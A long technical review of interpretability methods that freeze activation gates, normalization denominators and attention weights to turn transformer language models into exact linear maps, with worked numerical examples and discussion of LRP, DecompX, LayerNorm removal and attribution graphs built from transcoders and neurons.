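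Practical versions of LRP add a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to keep the division stable, which makes the result inexact. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fairly large $\epsilon$ of 0.1 to get smoother scores, so a unit that receives an input of 0.2 passes on only two thirds of its relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) instead recommends multiplying gradients by inputs, which needs no $\epsilon$ because it involves no division in a linear layer. Golden's method also needs no $\epsilon$, since the software computes the sigmoid directly instead of dividing by $x$.

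### The plain MLP

A plain MLP has one matrix, $W_{\text{up}}$, that produces the hidden units' inputs, an activation function, and a second matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, that returns the result to the residual stream. Without biases, its frozen form is

$$M=W_{\text{down}}\,\text{diag}(g)\,W_{\text{up}},\qquad g=\frac{f(W_{\text{up}}x^*)}{W_{\text{up}}x^*},$$

with the division done coordinate by coordinate. The diagonal holds one number per hidden unit. With ReLU these numbers are the zeros and ones of the mask, with SiLU they are sigmoid values, and with GELU they are values of $\Phi$.

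The product is also a sum over hidden units. If $u_k$ is row $k$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $d_k$ is column $k$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, then

$$M=\sum_k g_k\,d_k u_k^{\top}.$$

Unit $k$ measures how much of the direction $u_k$ is in the input and adds a multiple of $d_k$ to the output. These directions are part of the trained weights, so only the gates $g_k$ change from prompt to prompt.

The two-unit ReLU network from the previous section shows what happens when the activation is smooth. With SiLU in place of ReLU, it computes

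$$2\,\text{SiLU}(y_1+y_2)+3\,\text{SiLU}(y_1-y_2).$$

At (1, 3) the units again receive 4 and −2. Their gates are 0.982 and 0.119, so the second unit, which ReLU switched off completely, now has a small effect. The output is 7.141. The frozen map is

$$2(0.982)(1,1)+3(0.119)(1,-1)=(2.322,\ 1.606),$$

which gives $2.322\cdot1+1.606\cdot3=7.141$ (using unrounded entries). The ordinary Jacobian is (1.833, 2.378), and multiplying it by the input gives 8.966. With ReLU both matrices were (2, 2). With SiLU they disagree even about which input has the larger coefficient.

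### Biases inside the MLP

If the MLP has biases, the gates depend on them, because each gate responds to the full input of its unit. Holding the gates constant leaves

$$W_{\text{down}}\,\text{diag}(g)\,(W_{\text{up}}x+b_{\text{up}})+b_{\text{down}} = Mx+c,$$

$$c=W_{\text{down}}\,\text{diag}(g)\,b_{\text{up}}+b_{\text{down}}.$$

For example, SiLU$(x+1)$ at $x=1$ has a gate of 0.881 and an output of 1.762. Half of this comes from the input and half from the bias. With the extra coordinate that always equals 1, the layer becomes a single matrix:

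$$\begin{pmatrix} M & c\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}Mx+c\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row carries the 1 forward so that later layers can use it to add their own constants. The extra column of the final map corresponds to the net bias of a ReLU network, and it too changes with the input.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) deals with biases differently. It aims to explain the decisions of BERT-style text classifiers, which are transformers with plain GELU MLPs and biases. Earlier methods of this kind left out the MLP because it is nonlinear. DecompX writes the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts separately through every layer. At the activation function, it multiplies every part by the same factor, $f(x)/x$, computed from the whole vector, so the parts still add up to the model's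 actual vector.

If a network has no biases and the same factors are frozen, each token's part of the output exactly equals the frozen matrix for that token times its embedding. DecompX keeps only this product, which takes less memory than the matrix but can't show which directions the matrix responds to. Golden's papers cite neither DecompX nor LRP.

Modarressi and colleagues tried two treatments of the biases. One simply leaves them out, and the parts then no longer add up to the classifier's scores. The other divides each bias vector $b$ among the tokens, giving token $k$, whose part is $z_k$, the share

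$$\omega_k=\frac{|b\cdot z_k|}{\sum_j |b\cdot z_j|}.$$

If $b=(1,0)$ and two tokens have the parts (3, 0) and (−1, 5), the dot products are 3 and −1, so by absolute value the tokens get three quarters and one quarter of the bias. The total is now correct, but the division is a convention, and it gives the second token a quarter of the bias even though that token's part points away from it. Representing the bias with an extra coordinate is also exact, and it doesn't attribute a constant to tokens that didn't produce it.

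Modarressi and colleagues justify the slope by its simplicity and the requirement that the parts add up, and they call it an approximation of the activation function. They assume that the activation passes through the origin and always increases. GELU decreases over part of its negative range, which they ignore because the values there are small. The decrease doesn't affect exactness, because GELU's gate is positive everywhere and the identity $f(x)=g(x)\,x$ still holds. In standard tests of whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, DecompX did better than earlier methods based on gradients or vectors. This is stronger evidence for the whole method, which also added biases and the classifier's final layers to the analysis, than for the slope alone.

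### Gated MLPs and the choice of branch

Most current decoders use a gated MLP. The version with SiLU is called SwiGLU (Swish is another name for SiLU), and the version with GELU is called GeGLU. In both, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, $a$ from the matrix $W$ and $b$ from the matrix $Z$, after applying the activation to $a$. In SwiGLU the unit outputs

$$\text{SiLU}(a)\,b=\text{sigmoid}(a)\cdot a\cdot b .$$

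Freezing the sigmoid is not enough here, because the product $a\cdot b$ remains. *Bilinear Decomposition*, an introduction to gated layers without an activation function, calls such a layer bilinear. Like the product $x_1x_2$ in the earlier examples, it has degree two, so multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives twice the output. For $\text{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ at (2, 1), freezing only the sigmoid gives the row (0.881, 1.762). Multiplying this row by the input gives 3.523, but the actual output is 1.762.

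Ancona and colleagues found a similar problem and excluded multiplicative units from their framework. They used the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ to show that DeepLIFT, a method closely related to LRP, can produce contributions that don't add up to the output. At (2, 1), with a baseline of zero and the usual product rule, the contributions total 2, but the function equals 1.

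To get an exact map, the analyst has to hold one of the remaining factors constant as well, or average the maps that result from each choice. For $\text{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ at (2, 1), the options are:

| Held constant | Row | Credited to $x_1$ | Credited to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SiLU branch | (0, 1.762) | 0 | 1.762 |
| The sigmoid and the other branch | (0.881, 0) | 1.762 | 0 |
| Even split of the first two | (0.440, 0.881) | 0.881 | 0.881 |

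Every row returns 1.762, and so does any other weighted average of the first two, which is one instance of a more general non-uniqueness. For a whole MLP, the first two choices give the matrices

$$W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\text{SiLU}(Wx^*)\big)\,Z \quad\text{and}\quad W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\text{sigmoid}(Wx^*)\odot Zx^*\big)\,W .$$

Both have the same form as the frozen plain MLP, but their diagonals differ. The entries of the first can be as low as −0.278 and have no upper limit, while those of the second can be any number because they include the other branch's values. In both cases, a bias in the frozen branch only changes the numbers on the diagonal, while a bias in the unfrozen branch produces a constant term.

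In a real MLP both branches receive the same vector, so the choice of which branch to freeze can change the sign of an input's contribution as well as its size. Suppose $a=x_1+x_2$ and $b=x_1-x_2$. At $(x_1, x_2) = (1.5, 0.5)$ these equal 2 and 1, so the output is again 1.762. Freezing the SiLU branch gives the row (1.762, −1.762), so $x_1$ contributes 2.642 and $x_2$ contributes −0.881. Freezing the other branch gives (0.881, 0.881), with contributions of 1.321 and 0.440, so the contribution of $x_2$ is now positive.

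Freezing the SiLU branch puts all of the unit's nonlinearity into one frozen number. It also seems natural because engineers already call that branch the gate and think of it as selecting which parts of the other branch to keep. However, the unit multiplies the two branches, and their roles are nearly interchangeable when $a$ is large and positive. At $a=6$ the sigmoid is 0.998, so the unit outputs almost exactly $a\cdot b$, and either factor could be treated as the gate. The choice of which branch to freeze affects attribution. If $W$ detects a feature of the prompt, a map that freezes the SiLU branch includes this only as a larger or smaller number on the diagonal, and the output is attributed to whatever $Z$ responds to.

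### Which branch Golden freezes

For Llama, the first version of Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) gives an explicit equation that freezes the whole SiLU branch and leaves $Zx$ free, as in the first row of the table. The published version replaces this equation with one for SiLU alone, which freezes only the sigmoid, and states that a similar procedure works for SwiGLU. Applying the new equation to a gated MLP without freezing anything else would give twice the layer's correct output, so the older equation is the one to follow.

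Golden's account of the other two model families is less specific. The paper lists the activations as Swish for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and GELU for Gemma 3, and its appendix derives the frozen form of GELU without the gated product. Both families use these activations inside gated MLPs, so freezing the sigmoid or $\Phi$ still leaves a product of two branches. Golden must have dealt with that product, because the reported reconstructions are accurate to rounding error for both families, but every option in the table would give the same accuracy. The first version of the paper describes the procedure for Gemma 3 as similar to the one for Llama, which suggests that Golden froze the activated branch there too, although neither version specifies this.

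The missing detail matters most for claims about what a model responds to in its input. An MLP's output is a combination of the same columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ whichever branch is frozen, but the matrix on the input side is built from the rows of either $Z$ or $W$, depending on the choice. If the choice differed between two model families, their input directions could differ for that reason alone.

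## Freezing normalization denominators

Normalization offers fewer choices of what to freeze than a gated MLP does, because only its denominator is nonlinear. Holding the denominator constant gives an exact linear map but discards the part of the derivative that cancels changes in the vector's length.

### Which parts need freezing

For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the two common forms are

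$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\Gamma\,\frac{x}{r},\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}+\varepsilon},$$

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\Gamma\,\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned scales, $\beta$ is a learned shift, $\mu$ is the mean of the coordinates, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant such as $10^{-5}$ that prevents division by zero. Scaling by $\Gamma$ and subtracting the mean are both linear, and the subtraction is multiplication by the matrix $P=I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/d$. The shift makes LayerNorm affine, and the extra coordinate that always equals one can store it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that neighbouring layers can absorb the mean subtraction, the scale and the shift, leaving only the division.

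The frozen form of LayerNorm is therefore $\frac{1}{\sigma^*}\Gamma P x+\beta$, where $\sigma^*$ is the recorded denominator. The mean should not be frozen too. The vector (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.160, and it normalizes to (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389). If the mean is also frozen, the matrix becomes $I/2.160$, which maps the vector to (0.463, 0.926, 2.777). Each coordinate is then too high by 1.389, the mean divided by the standard deviation.

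Golden freezes RMSNorm by detaching the $x$ in the denominator but not the $x$ in the numerator. The paper writes the denominator as the square root of the variance, which is correct for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. For the vector (3, 4), the standard deviation is 0.5 and the root mean square is 3.536. A reimplementation should use the denominator the model computes, including $\varepsilon$.

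### The ordinary Jacobian of RMSNorm

Set the learned scales to 1. Differentiating $r^2=\|x\|^2/d+\varepsilon$ gives $2r\,\nabla r=2x/d$, so $\nabla r=x/(dr)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$J=\frac{I}{r}-\frac{x\,(\nabla r)^\top}{r^2}=\frac1r\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right).$$

Freezing keeps $I/r$ and drops the second term. Multiplying each matrix by $x$ shows the difference:

$$\frac{I}{r}\,x=\frac{x}{r},\qquad J\,x=\frac{\varepsilon}{r^2}\cdot\frac{x}{r}.$$

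The frozen map returns the normalized vector for any value of $\varepsilon$. The ordinary Jacobian returns zero if $\varepsilon=0$ and a tiny fraction of the normalized vector otherwise.

For $x=(3,4)$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the denominator is $\sqrt{25/2}=3.536$ and the output is (0.849, 1.131). The two matrices are

$$\frac{I}{r}=\begin{pmatrix}0.283&0\\0&0.283\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0.181&-0.136\\-0.136&0.102\end{pmatrix}.$$

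The first maps (3, 4) to (0.849, 1.131), and the second maps it to (0, 0). With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the second result would be less than a millionth the size of the output.

Both matrices multiply (4, −3), which is perpendicular to $x$, by 0.283. They differ only along $x$. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't change RMSNorm's output, as the ordinary Jacobian predicts, but the frozen map predicts that the output will double.

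### Why a transformer's ordinary Jacobian misses the output

Multiplying an ordinary Jacobian by the input gives the rate at which the output changes when every input embedding grows by the same proportion. In a transformer, the first normalization cancels this growth, so the first attention layer receives the same vectors as before and adds the same vectors to the stream. Write $x$ for all the embeddings together and $A$ for the attention layer. After that layer, the stream is

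$$y=x+A(\text{RMSNorm}(x)).$$

If we ignore $\varepsilon$, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian of $y$ by $x$ gives only $x$, so attention's contribution is missing. Applying the map with frozen denominators and attention weights to $x$ gives both $x$ and attention's contribution.

Later normalizations cancel less of the growth, because by then the stream also contains vectors that did not grow. The final normalization removes any remaining change parallel to the last stream vector. Denominators are only part of the explanation, because activation gates and attention weights also change with the input. In Golden's plots for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the ordinary Jacobian clearly fails to reproduce the output, while the detached Jacobian reproduces it closely.

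### Batch normalization is a loose precedent

Many image networks use batch normalization, which during training divides each channel by its standard deviation across a batch of examples. At test time, the layer instead divides by a stored value estimated during training. This division is linear, so the denominator doesn't need to be frozen.

Golden cites the denoisers from the earlier section as the precedent for freezing RMSNorm, and credits their designers with a batch-normalization layer that detaches the variance. In their paper, Mohan and colleagues instead describe removing the additive terms from batch normalization, including its mean parameter, and keeping the scale. Detaching the variance would make no difference at test time, when it is already a constant.

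A bias-free ReLU denoiser uses the same stored denominator for every image, so its ordinary Jacobian remains exact and holds throughout a region. A transformer computes a new denominator for every position in every prompt. The practice of detaching normalization statistics is a closer precedent. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) traces it to a 2019 study of LayerNorm and to interpretability methods from 2022 onwards.

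### Training without the denominator's derivative

In *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied why LayerNorm helps networks train. They built DetachNorm, which computes the same outputs as LayerNorm without the learned scale and shift, but treats the mean and standard deviation as constants when computing gradients. Any difference between networks trained with these two methods must therefore come from the missing derivatives of the mean and standard deviation.

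DetachNorm did worse than the normal version on six of eight datasets. On English–Vietnamese translation it scored 27.7 BLEU (a measure of translation quality), compared with 31.6, and on English–German the training diverged. Xu and colleagues then detached the two statistics separately. In the 12-layer networks, detaching the mean changed little, but detaching the standard deviation again made English–German training diverge and lowered the English–Vietnamese score to 29.8. In the networks with three or four layers, detaching the standard deviation did no harm and raised three of the four scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

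They conclude that the derivative of the denominator matters more in deeper networks, where it reduces the variance of the gradients. They prove that including this derivative never increases the variance of the gradient across coordinates, which supports the claim about variance. The evidence about depth is weaker because the deep networks were tested on different tasks (translation and language modelling) from the shallow ones (classification and parsing).

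Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test on query-key normalization, which divides each query and key by its own root mean square before attention compares them. They trained a 17.65-million-parameter language model with and without the derivative of the query denominator, using the same starting weights and data order. Removing the derivative raised the test loss by 0.060 nats per token, which is about a 6% increase in perplexity, and the loss rose in all six pairs of runs.

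Detaching the denominator can raise the loss even though, for a single query, the missing gradient term affects only its length, which the normalization divides out. One weight matrix produces the queries for every token, so an update that lengthens one query also changes the direction of others. To separate the effects of length and direction, Zhang and colleagues split the gradient error into parts. The part that only enlarges the query matrix made it 3.5 times larger but had no measurable effect on the loss. The other parts alone raised the loss by 0.074. When the model also had a learnable scale after the normalization, the loss increase from detaching fell to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues don't yet have an explanation for this.

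A frozen map is still exact despite these results, because the analyst applies it to a network that has already been trained normally. But the results show that the discarded derivative contains information about how the network responds to changes. Query and key denominators need no separate treatment in a frozen map because they affect the output only through the attention weights.

### Deleting large activations

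Removing part of a vector also changes its normalization denominator. For example, the root mean square of (100, 1, 1, 1) is 50.0, so each 1 normalizes to 0.02. If we set the 100 to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and each 1 normalizes to 1.15, about 58 times as much. With a frozen denominator, each 1 would still normalize to 0.02.

Real language models contain vectors like this, often at the first token of a prompt. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied them in models that combine ordinary attention layers with layers that use less compute and have a fixed-size memory. At the input to every ordinary attention layer, they set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero. They then either let the model recompute the denominator or froze it at its value from just before the change. The scores below are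 average accuracies on four tasks that require retrieving information.

| Model | No deletion | Deletion, denominator recomputed | Deletion, denominator frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M parameters | 28.91% | 4.49% | 15.23% |
| 1.3B parameters | 47.07% | 28.91% | 22.27% |

Deleting four random coordinates instead left both models close to normal, so the large coordinates matter. On average, freezing the denominator reduced the damage in the smaller model but increased it in the larger one. Freezing helped the smaller model on all four tasks. It hurt the larger model on three but raised its score on the fourth, question answering, from 11.72% to 21.09%.

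Su and colleagues conclude that rescaling affects the result but doesn't account for all of the damage. For frozen maps, this means that a frozen denominator can make a deletion look less or more harmful than it is. The experiment doesn't show that model size determines the direction of the error, because it includes only one model of each size and the larger one was also trained on five times as much text. Su and colleagues also froze the denominator only at the site of the deletion and ran the rest of the network normally.

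### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

Another option is to change the model so that its denominators don't depend on the input. Heimersheim did this with the smallest version of GPT-2 by replacing each LayerNorm denominator with its average over a few prompts. This is a stronger change than freezing the denominators for one input, because the same constants have to work for every prompt and the model's output changes.

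Replacing all the denominators with constants at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing them one at a time, with some further training after each step, worked. The first token and end-of-text markers have much larger denominators than other tokens, so they needed their own constant until near the end. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that received the same further training but kept LayerNorm. The process took about two hours on a single GPU.

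Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered collection of text, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best model of the same size with LayerNorm. On the unfiltered collection, the largest model's average loss was 130, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

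In these models normalization is affine for every input, so a frozen map needs to hold only the activation gates and attention weights constant. The models can also be used to measure how misleading a frozen denominator can be. Direct logit attribution, a common method, computes a component's contribution to each token's score by dividing the vector it adds to the residual stream by the recorded final denominator, then multiplying by the unembedding matrix. The alternative is to remove that vector from the final stream and recompute the denominator.

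A component's contribution with the denominator frozen can differ from its true effect. Suppose the vector (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) from one component and (0, 4) from another. With the denominator frozen at 3.536, the first component contributes (0.849, 0) to the normalized vector. If we remove it and recompute the denominator, the remaining (0, 4) becomes (0, 1.414) instead of (0, 1.131). The first component's true effect is therefore (0.849, −0.283), because its presence also shrinks the second coordinate.

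Baroni and colleagues compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. In the original model, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect size, and it was zero in the model without LayerNorm. The frozen contributions in the original model still add up exactly to the output, so an exact sum does not guarantee that each contribution equals the effect of removing that component.

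A frozen map includes the vectors that confidence neurons write, but not their effect on the model's confidence. These neurons, which Baroni and colleagues examined in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, write large vectors that affect every token's score about equally. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the neurons influence the prediction mainly through the final denominator, which controls how far apart the scores are. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the one without LayerNorm. The neurons are a counterexample to Heimersheim's argument that freezing denominators probably doesn't hide important behaviour because GPT-2 adapts so easily to constant ones.

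Baroni and colleagues found, however, that removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses ordinary gradients to estimate how a model's output would change if a vector inside the model took the value it has on a different prompt. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the error in these estimates, but Baroni and colleagues attribute the error that remains without it to the model's other nonlinearities.

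## Freezing attention weights, and the attribution graphs built on this step

Attention weights are the last of the three factors to freeze and the only one that depends on several positions at once. Freezing them makes each head a fixed linear rule for moving information from earlier positions to later ones. Researchers also use this step to build attribution graphs of the computation behind a single prediction.

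### A head with constant weights

Let $x_j$ be the normalized vector at position $j$, and let $a_{ij}$ be the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. At position $i$, a head with value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ adds

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

to the residual stream. With the weights held constant, the block of the map from position $j$ to position $i$ is $a_{ij}W_OW_V$. For a whole attention layer, including its residual connection, the block is

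$$B_{ij}=\delta_{ij}I+\sum_h a_{ij}^h\,W_O^hW_V^h\,N_j,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $N_j$ is the frozen normalization at position $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Within one head, all the blocks are multiples of the same matrix. That matrix has low rank, because a head's values usually have only 64 or 128 coordinates.

Suppose a head receives two tokens, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(1,1)$. To keep the numbers simple, let the attention score be the dot product of the two vectors, and let

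$$W_OW_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At position 2, the score is 1 for the first token and 2 for the second, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.269 and 0.731. The matrix maps $x_1$ to (0, 2) and $x_2$ to (1, 2), so the output is

$$0.269\,(0,2)+0.731\,(1,2)=(0.731,\ 2).$$

The frozen blocks for position 2 are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.269\\0.538&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{from position 1},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0.731\\1.462&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{from position 2}.$$

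If the first token were (3, 0), its score would rise to 3 and the two weights would swap. The head would then output (0.269, 4.924), but the frozen blocks would give (0.731, 3.076).

The fixed weights 0.269 and 0.731 replace the queries, the keys, their dot products and the softmax. With rotary position encoding, which most current decoders use, word order affects the frozen map only through these weights, because the encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but leaves the values unchanged. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each embedding. That vector passes through the value matrix with the rest of the input, so some positional information reaches the output linearly.

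### Small transformers as sums of paths

Elhage and colleagues expanded small attention-only models into sums of linear paths. They write a frozen head as $A\otimes W_OW_V$, where $A$ is the table of attention weights. $A$ mixes positions, and $W_OW_V$ acts on the vector at each position separately. In the two-token example, the rows of $A$ are (1, 0) and (0.269, 0.731).

For a model with one attention layer, an embedding matrix $W_E$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, the frozen map from tokens to scores is

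$$I\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_h A^h\otimes\left(W_U\,W_O^hW_V^h\,W_E\right).$$

The first term is the direct path, which uses only the current token to predict the next one. In each of the other terms, the matrix in brackets gives how much attending to any token changes the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this matrix has around 2.5 billion entries, but researchers can search it for the largest ones. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared mainly to copy, meaning that attending to a token raised the score of that same token.

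The formula also predicts a type of mistake. The current token influences a head only through the attention weights, so it can change how strongly an earlier token affects the output but not which next tokens that earlier token makes more likely. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models.

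In a two-layer model, one head can pass on what another has moved. The product of two frozen heads is

$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})\otimes(W_O^{h_2}W_V^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}W_V^{h_1}),$$

which they call a virtual attention head. To measure how much these products matter, they ran the model repeatedly with the recorded weights, limiting how many heads information could pass through. Removing the virtual heads had little effect on the loss.

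The second layer still depended on the first through its attention weights. The model contained induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They rely on a first-layer head that passes information about each token to the next position, where the second layer uses it to form keys. The frozen map includes the copying but not the search, because the attention weights that determine where to copy from are held constant.

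### How an attribution graph is built

For models that also have MLPs, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined frozen attention with a trained substitute for the MLPs. The paper applied this method to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges are linear effects of one feature on another.

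The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads one direction of the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones:

$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

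Ameisen and colleagues first replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and let the model compute its attention weights as usual. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

They then made the replacement exact for one prompt at a time. At every layer and position, they added a constant, called an error node, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also froze the attention weights and normalization denominators. The resulting local replacement model has the same activations and output scores as the original on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence that the features are good, because a transcoder with random weights would also give an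 exact result after this correction, with larger error nodes.

An edge measures how much a source feature $s$ adds to the input of a target feature $t$:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_\ell e_t^\top J_\ell\,d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ is the frozen linear map from where the source writes to where the target reads. Apart from the fixed normalization factors, it is a sum over routes. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which contributes a factor of the identity, or goes through an attention head, which contributes a factor of $a_{ij}W_OW_V$.

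For example, if a feature at the first position of the two-token head has activation 2 and writes the vector (1, 0), the head maps that vector to (0, 2) and gives it a weight of 0.269 at the second position. If a feature there reads the direction (0, 1), the edge between the two features is $2\times0.269\times2=1.076$.

No route in $J_\ell$ goes through an MLP, because the method treats all MLP outputs as constants when it computes an edge. *DifFRACT* points out that this also saves computation. The transcoder's reconstruction plus its error equals the MLP's recorded output by definition, so the software can return that output without running the transcoder.

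The edges into a feature sum to its pre-threshold input, and the threshold remains nonlinear. Golden's map instead keeps the MLPs as matrices with frozen gates, so the whole output can be divided among the input tokens. An attribution graph can't do this completely because its error nodes have no incoming edges. In one example graph, paths from the input tokens carried 61% of the influence on the output, and the rest came from error nodes.

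A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. One pruned graph shows how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter in the right place. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it acts mainly by changing the attention weights, an effect the graph leaves out.

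### Testing the graphs

Because the output matches by construction, Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. This changed the last digit but not the approximate size, as expected from the graph.

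For a broader test, they estimated how much each feature influences every other feature through all the paths between them. They took the absolute values of the edges, scaled them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and added up paths of every length:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

They then removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72.

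In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, and compared the effects at later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The agreement became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effect. They suspect that the frozen denominators cause much of the error in size.

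These results are weaker evidence because the researchers also froze the original model's attention weights during the tests, so the tests can't detect errors that arise when changing a feature also changes where heads attend. Freezing attention also makes the direct effect of one feature on another almost certain to match the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues say this part of the confirmation comes "for free". The tests are informative about whether effects on features further downstream also match the graph. In the case studies, the researchers often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

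### Graphs made of ordinary neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train, and its errors leave part of the computation unexplained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's own neurons, meaning the coordinates of the MLP's hidden vector just before the final matrix.

They applied relevance patching (RelP) to Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the normalization denominators, the attention weights and the sigmoid inside SiLU. The product of the two MLP branches is still nonlinear, so they halved the gradient through it. This gives the even split between branches described earlier and keeps the total contribution the same from layer to layer. *RelP* (2025) reports that the method estimates the effect of replacing activations more accurately than ordinary gradients do.

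Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, and let $x'$ be the same sentence with a singular subject. The importance of a neuron with activation $v$ is

$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

with the derivative taken in the frozen model. They ranked the neurons by this score, kept the highest ones, and set all the others to their average values. A set of neurons is faithful if keeping only that set preserves the model's preference for the correct verb, and complete if removing it destroys the preference. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. They ran this test on the original model with nothing frozen, so it is real evidence that freezing identified important neurons. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared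 with ten for integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients between two inputs.

Arora and colleagues then tested the connections between neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they kept 10% of the candidate edges and still preserved over 80% of the model's preference. They got the best results by blocking gradients through the MLPs between two neurons, so that each edge measured only a direct effect, as in the transcoder graphs.

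They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group led it to name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. They chose the 23 neurons and the steering strengths by hand, so the example is better evidence that interpretable neurons exist than of how completely they explain the answer.

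*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applied similar rules to the Pythia models, which have plain GELU MLPs and therefore need no rule for dividing a product. In the 1-billion-parameter model, all 18 neurons of the final circuit were among the 35 with the highest RelP scores. Integrated gradients also placed all 18 in its top 35. The researchers built the circuit from candidates they had chosen using RelP, so RelP's ranking of them can't show whether it missed important neurons.

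Researchers can also trace a graph back from the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream, instead of from the next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this with cross-layer transcoders in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* A probe's score is the dot product of the stream with a fixed direction, so that direction can serve as the graph's endpoint in place of a token's score.

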